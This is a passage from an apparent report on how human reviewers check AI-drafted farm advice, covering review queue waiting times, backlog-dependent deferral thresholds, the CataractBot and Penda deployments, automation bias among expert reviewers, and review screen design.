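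| Flagged drafts an hour | Reviewers busy | Average wait | 95% of drafts wait less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 8 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 26 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 56 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Questions come in clusters by chance, and reviewers work through the resulting backlog in whatever time new questions leave them. When 15 questions arrive an hour, reviewers can clear five drafts from the backlog each hour, but when 19 arrive they can clear only one. Ten questions arriving together can then delay everyone for the rest of the day.

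The formula assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around six minutes (an exponential distribution), that both reviewers work without a break from one shared queue, and that no farmer gives up. It also assumes that the queue has been running long enough to settle. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long. At 19 questions an hour, the queue would take days of continuous work to reach its average length, so a team that starts each morning with nothing waiting would have shorter waits than the table shows. Surges break the assumption of a steady rate and make the waits longer.

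A service should do this calculation before it changes a threshold. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold for pesticides raised the number of flagged drafts from 150 to 200 a day. That is 20 an hour, the most two reviewers can finish, so the queue would never settle at a steady length. A third reviewer would cut the average wait to less than three minutes.

### Why farm questions arrive in surges

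Farmers in one district grow much the same crops in the same weather, so many of them need the same advice in the same week. In *What a million Indian farmers say?*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2021) examined 10.98 million questions that India's Kisan Call Centres, the government's telephone helplines, received from 2015 to 2020. About 867,000 of them were about a named pest. Questions about whitefly peaked between January and April, and questions about aphids and stem borers peaked twice a year.

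Pest outbreaks add to the seasonal questions. The data show bursts of questions about whitefly in Punjab and Haryana in 2015, armyworm in Andhra Pradesh maize in 2018 and locusts across the north in 2020. The first whitefly and armyworm questions came about seven weeks before a national newspaper reported the attacks. A service that counts questions by pest and district might therefore have time to find more reviewers, although a few early calls are easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight.

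Rain also increases the number of calls. Karnataka's rain helpline took about 814,000 calls in the 2021 monsoon, according to Deccan Herald, and July was the busiest month, when several districts had too much rain. An official quoted in Indian Cooperative put calls to the Kisan Call Centres at more than 35,000 a day in the monsoon, and the article attributes changes in the number to the weather and the sowing season. *Decision-Oriented Information Systems for Farmers* (Gandhi and Johnson, 2017) gives an average of a little over 16,000 a day for 2016–17. The two figures may come from different years, but a service that hires reviewers for an average day will have too few in July.

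A surge also lasts longer for the reviewers than for the farmers. Suppose an armyworm outbreak raises the number of flagged drafts from 15 to 30 an hour for four hours. The two reviewers fall behind by ten an hour, so 40 drafts are waiting at the end, and the newest of them will wait two hours. When the flow returns to 15, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only five an hour, so they need another eight hours to clear it.

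In a surge, though, many questions are the same. *Agribot* (2025) reports that 92% of calls to the helpline in Maharashtra in 2017 were redundant. If 30 farmers ask about armyworm in young maize on the same morning, the service can group the draft answers and have an agronomist check one for all of them, provided the facts that affect the treatment match.

### CataractBot: the wait in practice

The fullest record of how long reviewers take comes from CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot that Microsoft Research built with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India, for people about to have cataract surgery and the relatives who look after them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 weeks of its use. The hospital signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. They sent 1,992 messages: 1,268 medical questions, 529 logistical ones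 (about appointments or insurance, for instance) and 195 greetings and other small talk.

CataractBot sends every answer at once and has a person verify it later. A question goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 answers from the hospital's own documents, on average in about 9 seconds. The answer carries a question mark to show that nobody has verified it.
2. The patient's surgeon receives the question and the answer, and marks whether the answer is accurate and complete. Logistical questions go to a patient coordinator instead.
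3. If the expert approves, the question mark becomes a green tick and the patient gets a notification.
4. If the expert rejects the answer, a red cross appears and the patient is asked to wait for a correction. The expert types a rough note, which GPT-4 merges with the first answer.
5. If nobody has responded after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor or coordinator. After six hours both experts get a reminder, and lists of overdue questions follow at 8 am, noon and 4 pm.

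Verification took 160 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 135 minutes. The second expert received 52% of the medical questions and 69% of the logistical ones, so the three-hour limit was a routine part of the process.

Erlang's formula would have predicted almost no wait. Five doctors and two coordinators shared 1,797 answers over 24 weeks, or about 11 a day. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier pilot with 49 patients and relatives, in which one doctor estimated that an answer took 15 to 20 seconds to check. At that speed the whole group had less than four minutes of checking a day, plus a few minutes for corrections. The wait arose because the doctors were operating or seeing patients. In the pilot, replies were most frequent from 4 to 5 pm, when most of the day's work was over, and from 1 to 2 pm, at lunch. One doctor used the phone only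 during breaks. Another had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages and missed some of the bot's. An extension officer who visits farms all day would probably be just as hard to reach, even with only a few drafts to review. For such reviewers, setting aside a fixed half hour twice a day may shorten the wait more than sending them fewer drafts would.

The experts approved about three quarters of the answers and rejected 319. Of those, 145 were replies of "I don't know". The other 174 were substantive answers, which were available to patients for an average of more than two and a half hours before an expert rejected them. Most needed something added, and factual corrections were uncommon. Sachdeva and colleagues found only five invented answers in the whole deployment. The logs don't show whether anyone acted on a bad answer before an expert corrected it.

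The experts left 149 answers unverified, almost all of them logistical. They left 25% of the logistical questions unverified, compared with 1% of the medical ones. The main cause was a surge on the day before surgery, when patients sent 38% of all their logistical questions, often the same one several times. One relative asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine suggested questions in search of an answer. The coordinators also had little reason to verify these answers, since a reply about one patient's appointment couldn't go into the knowledge base and save them later work. For 18 of the 149, an expert rejected the answer but never supplied a correction, so the patients knew it was wrong but were still waiting for the right one.

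The share of answers that experts marked accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four, as the hospital added corrections to the knowledge base. The study had no comparison group, so easier questions or more lenient doctors could explain part of the rise. The share of failing answers fell from 34% to 15%, so a farm service that made the same progress and flagged mainly the answers likely to fail could cut its reviewers' load by about half.

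### A threshold that falls as the backlog grows

CataractBot's doctors saw every answer, whatever the backlog. A service that flags only some drafts can let the backlog affect which ones it flags. The fixed-cost threshold of 1 − *c*/*w*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *w* the cost of a wrong answer, does not depend on the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm add the queue to the calculation. They divide time into rounds, and a question may arrive in each round. The service incurs a cost of *w* if it sends a wrong answer, *c* if it flags the draft, and a small waiting cost in every round for each question in the queue.

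The best rule is to flag a draft if its chance of being correct is below 1 − *M*/*w*, where *M* is the full cost of one more review. That cost is *c* plus the cost of the extra waiting the review causes for this question and those behind it. Saketos and colleagues prove that *M* never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold never rises. If reviewers finished every draft instantly, *M* would equal *c* and the rule would be the fixed-cost rule.

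The team's main experiment set the cost of a wrong answer at 1, a review at 0.25 and waiting at 0.03 a round. The expert finished a review in 35% of rounds, or one every 2.9 rounds on average. The thresholds are easiest to work out for the last round, when no more questions will arrive:

| Questions already waiting | Expected wait of a new one | Cost of that wait | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.06 | 0.69 |
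| 2 | 7.6 rounds | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 13.3 rounds | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The fixed-cost threshold would be 0.75 throughout. With four questions waiting, the service should send a draft that has only a 40% chance of being correct, because the expected loss from sending it is 0.60, while the loss from reviewing it is 0.65 (0.25 for the review and 0.40 for the delay). Earlier in the day, the thresholds are no higher than these and usually lower, because a flagged draft also delays questions that haven't arrived yet.

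To use this rule, the service needs an estimate of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It can get this only from the drafts it flags, once a reviewer has checked them. If the first few drafts reviewed at some level happen to be correct, a service that relies on the plain average will treat that level as safe and stop flagging its drafts, so it will get no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

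The KTH algorithm avoids this by first assuming that the model is always wrong, then using the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. With a planned total of 100,000 questions, it treats nine correct drafts out of ten as an accuracy of only 15%, 90 out of 100 as 68%, and 900 out of 1,000 as 84%. An estimate that is too low leads to more reviews, which correct it, whereas one that is too high stops the reviews that would show it is wrong.

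Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations with small Qwen models answering mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They measured its extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. For one model on 100,000 medical questions, the extra loss was equivalent to about 100 wrong answers, and a less cautious variant reduced this to 40. Using plain averages gave a loss of about 2,240, and taking the model's confidence at face value gave about 2,580. Only 79% of the medical answers on which all 20 of the model's attempts agreed were correct. Learning the accuracies but ignoring the queue produced the largest loss, about 7,610.

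Taking the queue into account made no difference when reviews finished before the next question arrived. For one small model whose confidence on mathematics was already nearly calibrated, trusting the score led to a slightly lower cost than the better variant (102 against 115). In a separate simulation with invented data, giving waiting time 100 times the weight cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2, but it also reduced the share of users who got a correct answer from 91% to 81%.

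The model assumes that experts are always right, which matters more for farm advice than any of its other simplifications. Missed errors lower this threshold, just as they lower the fixed-cost threshold. If reviewers caught 80% of errors, it would fall from 0.35 to 0.19 when four questions are waiting. Missed errors also distort what the algorithm learns, because it counts every wrong draft that a reviewer approves as evidence that the chatbot is accurate. It then flags fewer drafts of that kind. Starting from pessimistic estimates doesn't prevent this, because the false evidence comes from the reviews themselves.

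The model also assumes that the mix of questions stays the same and that every wait is equally harmful. Neither assumption holds during an outbreak. If the backlog consists of questions about a new pest, lowering the threshold would send out unreviewed answers on the subject where the chatbot is least reliable. It seems safer to lower the threshold during a backlog only for low-harm questions, and to keep flagging pesticide doses and new pests by rule, however long the queue gets.

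### Which question goes first

Changing the order of the queue costs nothing and helps the farmers who would lose the most by waiting. A simple way to set priority is to multiply harm (the possible loss) by urgency (the share of that loss that each hour of waiting puts at risk). The amounts here are invented, except for the sesame loss, which is roughly Wu's figure.

| Flagged question | Possible loss | At risk per hour | Priority |
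|---|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller for 25 acres of sesame, unchecked plan already sent | $22,000 | 1% | 220 |
| Goat with a bloated belly | $60 | 25% | 15 |
| Armyworm in an acre of maize | $150 | 2% | 3 |
| Weedkiller for 25 acres of sesame, nothing sent yet | $22,000 | 0.01% | 2.2 |
| Fertiliser for next month's wheat | $100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The sesame question appears twice because its urgency depends on what the farmer has already received. Delaying weeding by a day does little damage, but a farmer who has a wrong plan could start spraying at any moment. Reviews are therefore more urgent when a service sends answers before checking them.

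If reviews differ much in length, the service should rank answers by priority divided by expected review time, a method queueing theorists call the cμ rule. A two-minute check with a priority of 3 then goes ahead of a ten-minute check with a priority of 10.

Priority helps most when few questions are urgent. Suppose 4 of the 19 flagged drafts an hour are urgent and reviewers always take those next. Under the same assumptions as before, the urgent ones wait about 3.5 minutes and the others about 69, while the overall average stays at 56. If 15 of the 19 are urgent, those wait 11 minutes and the other 4 wait nearly four hours. The fertiliser question might never reach the front during a long surge, so its priority should rise the longer it waits.

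### Matching by language and district

A reviewer has to understand the farmer's language and should ideally know the district, but each requirement splits the queue. Suppose the two reviewers read different languages and each gets half of the 15 drafts an hour. The average wait rises from 8 minutes to 18, because one reviewer may sit idle while the other has five drafts waiting. At 19 drafts an hour, the same split raises the average wait from 56 minutes to nearly two hours.

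India's helplines show how small the groups can get. The five call centres that Gandhi and Johnson studied had 210 advisers for 18 states and territories and 14 languages. That is an average of 15 per language, before allowing for shifts or subjects. The government has since organised the network more by region. It now has 22 centres, renamed Kisan Helpline Centres in 2026, including a new one in Agartala for three north-eastern states, according to IANS's *Dedicated Kisan Helpline Centre launched to support farmers of three NE states* (2026). The government told the Parliament of India that farmers in Tamil Nadu reach advisers at their own state's agricultural university.

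A service should send each draft only to reviewers who read its language, but it can treat the farmer's district as a preference. It could offer the draft to a local reviewer for the first 20 minutes, say, and then to anyone who reads the language. Including reviewers from other districts helps in an outbreak, when every agronomist in the affected district is busy but those elsewhere may not be. Reviewers who read two languages are especially useful because they can help with whichever queue is longer.

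### Nights, weekends and time limits

Chatbots can draft answers overnight, when reviewers aren't working. Karnataka's farmer call centre has 21 staff for more than 500 calls a day and is open from 8 am to 7 pm, according to the Kannada newspaper Prajavani in *ರೈತ ಕರೆ ಕೇಂದ್ರಕ್ಕೆ ದೂರುಗಳ ಸುರಿಮಳೆ* (2026). If reviewers kept the same hours, a draft flagged just after closing would wait 13 hours before anyone could look at it.

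The night's questions then delay the next day's. If only three flagged drafts an hour arrive overnight, 39 are waiting at 8 am. If two reviewers finish five more drafts an hour than arrive during the day, they need until almost 4 pm to clear the backlog. With a third reviewer in the morning, they would clear it before 11. If the two reviewers also take weekends off, they can't keep up, because about 1,430 drafts arrive in a week and they can finish only 1,100.

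Official hours can also overstate how long experts are available. Business Standard's *How Kisan Call Centres work* (2015) described a Delhi office that handled questions too hard for the state centres. The three experts there turned down the server every day from one to two so that the phone wouldn't ring during lunch. A service should therefore measure how long drafts wait, by hour and by day of the week.

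A time limit is useful only if something definite happens when it runs out. The service can pass the draft to another reviewer, send it unreviewed, or tell the farmer that no checked answer is available. CataractBot's hand-over after three hours brought nearly all its medical questions to an expert. ASHABot, which needed a majority of several nurses to agree, took 59 hours to deliver an agreed answer. The limit should depend on the urgency, because three hours would be too long to wait for advice on a sick goat but shorter than necessary for a question about next month's fertiliser.

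Sending the draft when time runs out is reasonable if the likely harm is small and the answer is clearly labelled as unchecked. It is a bad default for pesticide doses. In a surge, many drafts would reach the limit together and go out unreviewed in the week when farmers were asking most about spraying. For those questions, the service should send the draft to a second reviewer well before the limit. If neither reviewer responds in time, it should give the farmer the number of a staffed helpline.

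### What the farmer hears meanwhile

While a draft is in the queue, the service can send it as a provisional answer, send only safe interim steps, or stay silent.

The hospital staff who helped design CataractBot chose provisional answers because they expected that patients who got no reply would phone repeatedly or search online. Some patients in the pilot still checked urgent answers on Google while they waited for a doctor. One relative pointed out that if eye drops are due every two hours, a reply that takes longer is useless. Withholding a doubtful answer keeps a farm service from giving bad advice itself, but farmers who hear nothing will probably ask a neighbour, a pesticide dealer or a general chatbot such as the one Wu used, and may get bad advice there.

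A provisional answer is risky because the farmer may act on it before the correction arrives. Suppose that each hour, one in ten of the farmers who have an answer but haven't yet acted on it does so. In the example with 150 flagged drafts, 60 were wrong and the reviewers caught 48 of them.

| Time until the correction | Farmers who have already acted | Of 48 corrections, in time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 1% | 47 |
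| 56 minutes | 9% | 44 |
| 160 minutes, as in CataractBot | 24% | 36 |
| 13 hours, overnight | 75% | 12 |

With CataractBot's delay, the reviewers would still catch 80% of the wrong answers, but they would correct only 60% of all wrong answers in time. The rate of one in ten is a guess. A farmer who asks about a sick animal may act within minutes, and one who has to buy a product in town may take days. A service could call a sample of farmers to find out how soon they act on different kinds of advice.

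A warning would lower the risk only if farmers notice it. Wu missed the small print at the top of his conversation. CataractBot's question mark was attached to the answer itself, and staff explained it to each patient in person, which a national phone line can't do. A voice call can't show an icon, so the service would have to say that nobody has checked the advice yet. It would have to say this before giving the dose, since a farmer may hang up after hearing it.

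Farmers can avoid much of the danger by taking safe interim steps that are worth doing whatever the final answer is. Agronomists can approve these steps in advance for each crop and problem. Mukherjee (2026), in *Hot, Humid Conditions In India Could Increase Pest Infestation, Say Scientists*, reports advice of this kind from the Indian Agricultural Research Institute. The institute advises rice growers to inspect the base of their plants for brown planthoppers, which look like mosquitoes, and to set three or four pheromone traps an acre to monitor stem borers. It advises treating stem borers and leaf folders only when there are enough of them for the damage to justify the cost, and says growers can consult an expert before spraying. A farmer can inspect the plants while the draft is in the queue and report the count, which the original question probably didn't give the reviewer.

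Interim steps can do harm too. "Don't spray yet" is poor advice if armyworm is stripping the maize and the reply won't come until Monday. The agronomists who write the steps should decide how long each one stays safe, and the service can use that period as the time limit for the review.

No trial seems to have compared the three options with farmers. A sensible starting point is to send provisional answers where a mistake would do little harm, and only interim steps for pesticides, animal drugs and anything else that can't be undone. In both cases the service should tell the farmer when to expect the checked answer, giving a time it can nearly always meet. At 15 flagged drafts an hour, that would be within about 45 minutes, even though the average wait is only 8 minutes. At 19 an hour, it would be more than three hours, and a farmer who has booked a sprayer for the afternoon could then decide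 whether to postpone it.

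## How well reviewers catch wrong answers

Waiting for a checked answer helps a farmer only if the reviewer catches the mistakes. The earlier examples used an assumed catch rate of 80%, but in the experiment most similar to a farm service's review, doctors caught only about a third of the mistakes.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and recorded what the doctors changed before "sending" the replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The medical reference service epocrates adds that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts without any edits. They must therefore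 have edited roughly another quarter of the wrong drafts without fixing the error. A service that counts every edit as a correction would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

At that catch rate, the reviewers in the four-band example would correct 20 of the 60 wrong drafts flagged each day instead of 48, and the threshold for ordinary questions would fall from 0.75 to 0.4. The experiment was small and the messages weren't real, so another group's catch rate could be quite different. No one appears to have run a similar test with agronomists. An acceptance rate, such as the one Li and colleagues recorded for extension officers in Ghana, can't replace such a test because it doesn't show how many approved drafts were wrong.

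### Where a review goes wrong

A reviewer has to understand the question, judge the draft answer, and then approve, edit or replace it. Reviewers can't understand the question when the system has garbled it, as ASHABot's nurses found. Most experiments concern how reviewers judge the draft, especially automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

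A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because that difference is averaged over all six cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they occurred, if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally.

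The doctors had 75 minutes, or more than 12 for each case, so haste doesn't explain the result. The farm reviewers in the queueing example have six minutes per answer, and one CataractBot doctor estimated spending 15 to 20 seconds. Fatigue could make reviewers miss more wrong answers, though none of these trials measured it.

Experience helps, but the evidence differs on how much. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

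| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, found that the AI's false alarms misled inexperienced readers. They rated 63% of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that false alarms don't mislead experts.

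Fluent writing may add to the problem through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring could explain why the doctors who edited a draft left its error in place. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

The last step can fail because a bad draft takes longer to repair than to replace. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may lose time editing AI replies to patients because they have to remove errors and unnecessary details. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. A farm reviewer should therefore be able to discard a draft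 and start again as easily as approve it. Most flagged drafts in the 40% band would need at least a correction.

### What the reviewer knows that the model doesn't

Adding a person can make a good system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

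The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
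| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This favours reviewing only flagged answers. An agronomist who would be right 90% of the time alone is more accurate than the model on drafts with a 70% chance of being correct, but less accurate on drafts with a 98% chance. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so a general agronomist probably outperforms them on fewer subjects now.

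Most of these experiments asked people to choose between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination had a small advantage of 0.19, which could be chance. Review involves both choosing and creating, because reviewers judge drafts and rewrite them.

Even a strong agronomist reviewing an answer usually can't see the field. A draft that blames a nitrogen shortage for yellow maize leaves may fit the farmer's description when the real cause is waterlogged soil. The best evidence on this problem comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In the study, 21 community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient independently and later rated both plans without knowing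 which was which.

Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and judged that the model's feedback lowered that share by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Information missing from the records may not explain the whole gap, because Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 partly for their extreme ratings, and the academic doctors had more training. Still, the gap suggests that a plan can look better on paper without suiting the patient.

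A farm reviewer works from records too, so a photograph or a way to ask the farmer one question may improve the review more than another page of reference material.

### When wrong answers are rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory search task in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. The effect occurs in specialists too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes mammography readers who missed cancers when 1% of cases had one and found the same cancers when 50% did.

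Flagging should help with this, because reviewers who often find mistakes have a reason to keep looking. In the four-band example with the 0.75 threshold, 40% of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with about 4% of the rest. But frequent errors don't eliminate automation bias. Reviewers still showed it in Biro's experiment, where 22% of the drafts contained errors, and in the Pakistani trial, where half the cases did.

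A higher share of errors can also lead reviewers to see mistakes that aren't there. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found that students looking for cancerous blood cells raised more false alarms as the cells became more common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that sorting scans by risk could shift radiologists' judgement in the same way. In the farm example, 90 of the 150 flagged drafts are correct, and a suspicious reviewer could make some of them worse.

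Errors are probably rarer in drafts flagged by rule than in low-scoring ones. Perhaps only about 3 in 100 pesticide answers contradict expert advice, so the most dangerous errors are also among the rarest in the queue, and a reviewer may stop reading closely after 30 sound answers. Mixing the two kinds of draft would raise the overall share of errors, but if the screen shows why each draft was flagged, reviewers will soon learn which kind is usually fine.

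### Trust in whatever has no flag

Flagging some answers may lead reviewers to assume that the others are safe. In experiments reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around what it had supposedly found. Those who overestimated its accuracy did much worse on images where it had missed the target, because they didn't search thoroughly when there was no box.

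If the service highlights a doubtful waiting period in a flagged draft, the reviewer may check that and skip the dose next to it. A highlight helps direct attention, but the reviewer should still have to confirm the product, the crop and the dose.

No reviewer sees an unflagged answer, so only the farmer decides whether to trust it. Farmers who know that agronomists check doubtful answers may reasonably assume that someone has approved the rest, though no study seems to have tested whether farmers do. It is probably safest to tell them that the answer is automatic and nobody has checked it.

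### The Penda trials in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how professionals respond to flags. It covers AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The clinician writes the notes and the treatment plan, and GPT-4o checks them in the background, which is the reverse of a farm service where a person checks the chatbot's answers. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician always makes the final decision.

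Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 from the notes, without knowing who had used the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

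The flags had little effect at first. In the opening month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, whose clinicians never saw the alerts. Penda then changed several things:

- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that alerts often arrived too late, and engineers cut the average response to under three seconds.
- Managers asked clinicians to enter their notes before sending patients to the pharmacy, while they could still change the plan.
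- Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped.
- Each clinician received a personal rate of unresolved red alerts and a ranking among colleagues.

The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts to begin with, which suggests they learned from the alerts. But the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts got worse again towards the end, so coaching didn't work for everyone.

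The colours were informative, except about tests. The table shows how often the panel found an error, by the last colour the tool gave (or would have given) for that part of the visit.

| Last colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The panel still found an error in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick. Its judgments were uncertain, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. CataractBot's doctors also sometimes contradicted one another, so a farm service can't assume that its experts will agree on which drafts are wrong.

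To test whether patients did better, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomized 103 Penda clinicians and followed 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no effect. The notes clearly improved. This fits the Nigerian finding that better paperwork needn't mean better care, although treatment failure was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

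Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%. Unlike the earlier rollout, this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

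Some alerts mattered. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed. But a farm service should expect many reviewers to ignore a warning, or act on only part of it, unless somebody follows up.

### Which review screens help

**Answering first.** If reviewers write their own answer before they see the draft, the draft can't anchor it. The Nigerian health workers did this but still judged the model's advice poorly. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. No group saw the advice first, so the study can't show whether that would have been worse. Writing a full answer also uses up most of the time the draft was meant to save. For pesticides, a reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer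 enter only the product and dose, and let a program compare them with the draft.

The Nigerian system also made it awkward to report a mistake. Health workers reported model errors in only 0.5% of visits, possibly because they had to write an explanation each time. Reviewers should be able to reject a draft with one tap and explain why later.

**Showing the reason for the flag.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average. In a more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. These doctors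 scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial didn't test each addition separately, but a case-specific rating from other models seems more useful than the answering model's own confidence. However, other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones.

A general warning takes almost no effort to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit in its title, but the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

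A link to a source helps only if the reviewer opens it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with different limits on how many lookups it could make. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a related test, it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up the line that showed the error. People may behave differently, but the results suggest putting the pesticide register's entry beside the dose, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

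Sources help reviewers less when the draft leaves something out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that AI judges were close to chance at noticing what a medical note left out. They cite another study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which gives human reviewers an advantage over AI judges. The AI judges improved when they first listed the facts the note should contain and then checked for each one. A short checklist for each type of question might help agronomists in the same way.

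**Planting errors.** A service can slip drafts with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If a farm service adds five such drafts a day to the 150 flagged ones, it will have about 100 results after 20 working days. A measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The service must make sure none of these drafts reaches a farmer or the knowledge base.

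Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. When the researchers added images that contained the letter and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. An earlier version of the method did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planted dose errors probably won't help reviewers notice a wrong harvest date. Adding eight planted wrong answers to a batch of 100 pesticide answers, three of them already wrong, would raise the share of wrong answers to about 10%.

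**Using two reviewers.** A second reviewer helps if either one can stop the draft. Requiring a majority to stop it can make things worse when most reviewers miss the error. When Epping and colleagues had the students look for cancerous cells, and 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them and the majority vote of seven missed even more. The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

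| Who has to object | Errors caught if each reviewer catches a third | Errors caught if each catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 33% | 80% |
| Either of two | 56% | 96% |
| At least two of three | 26% | 90% |

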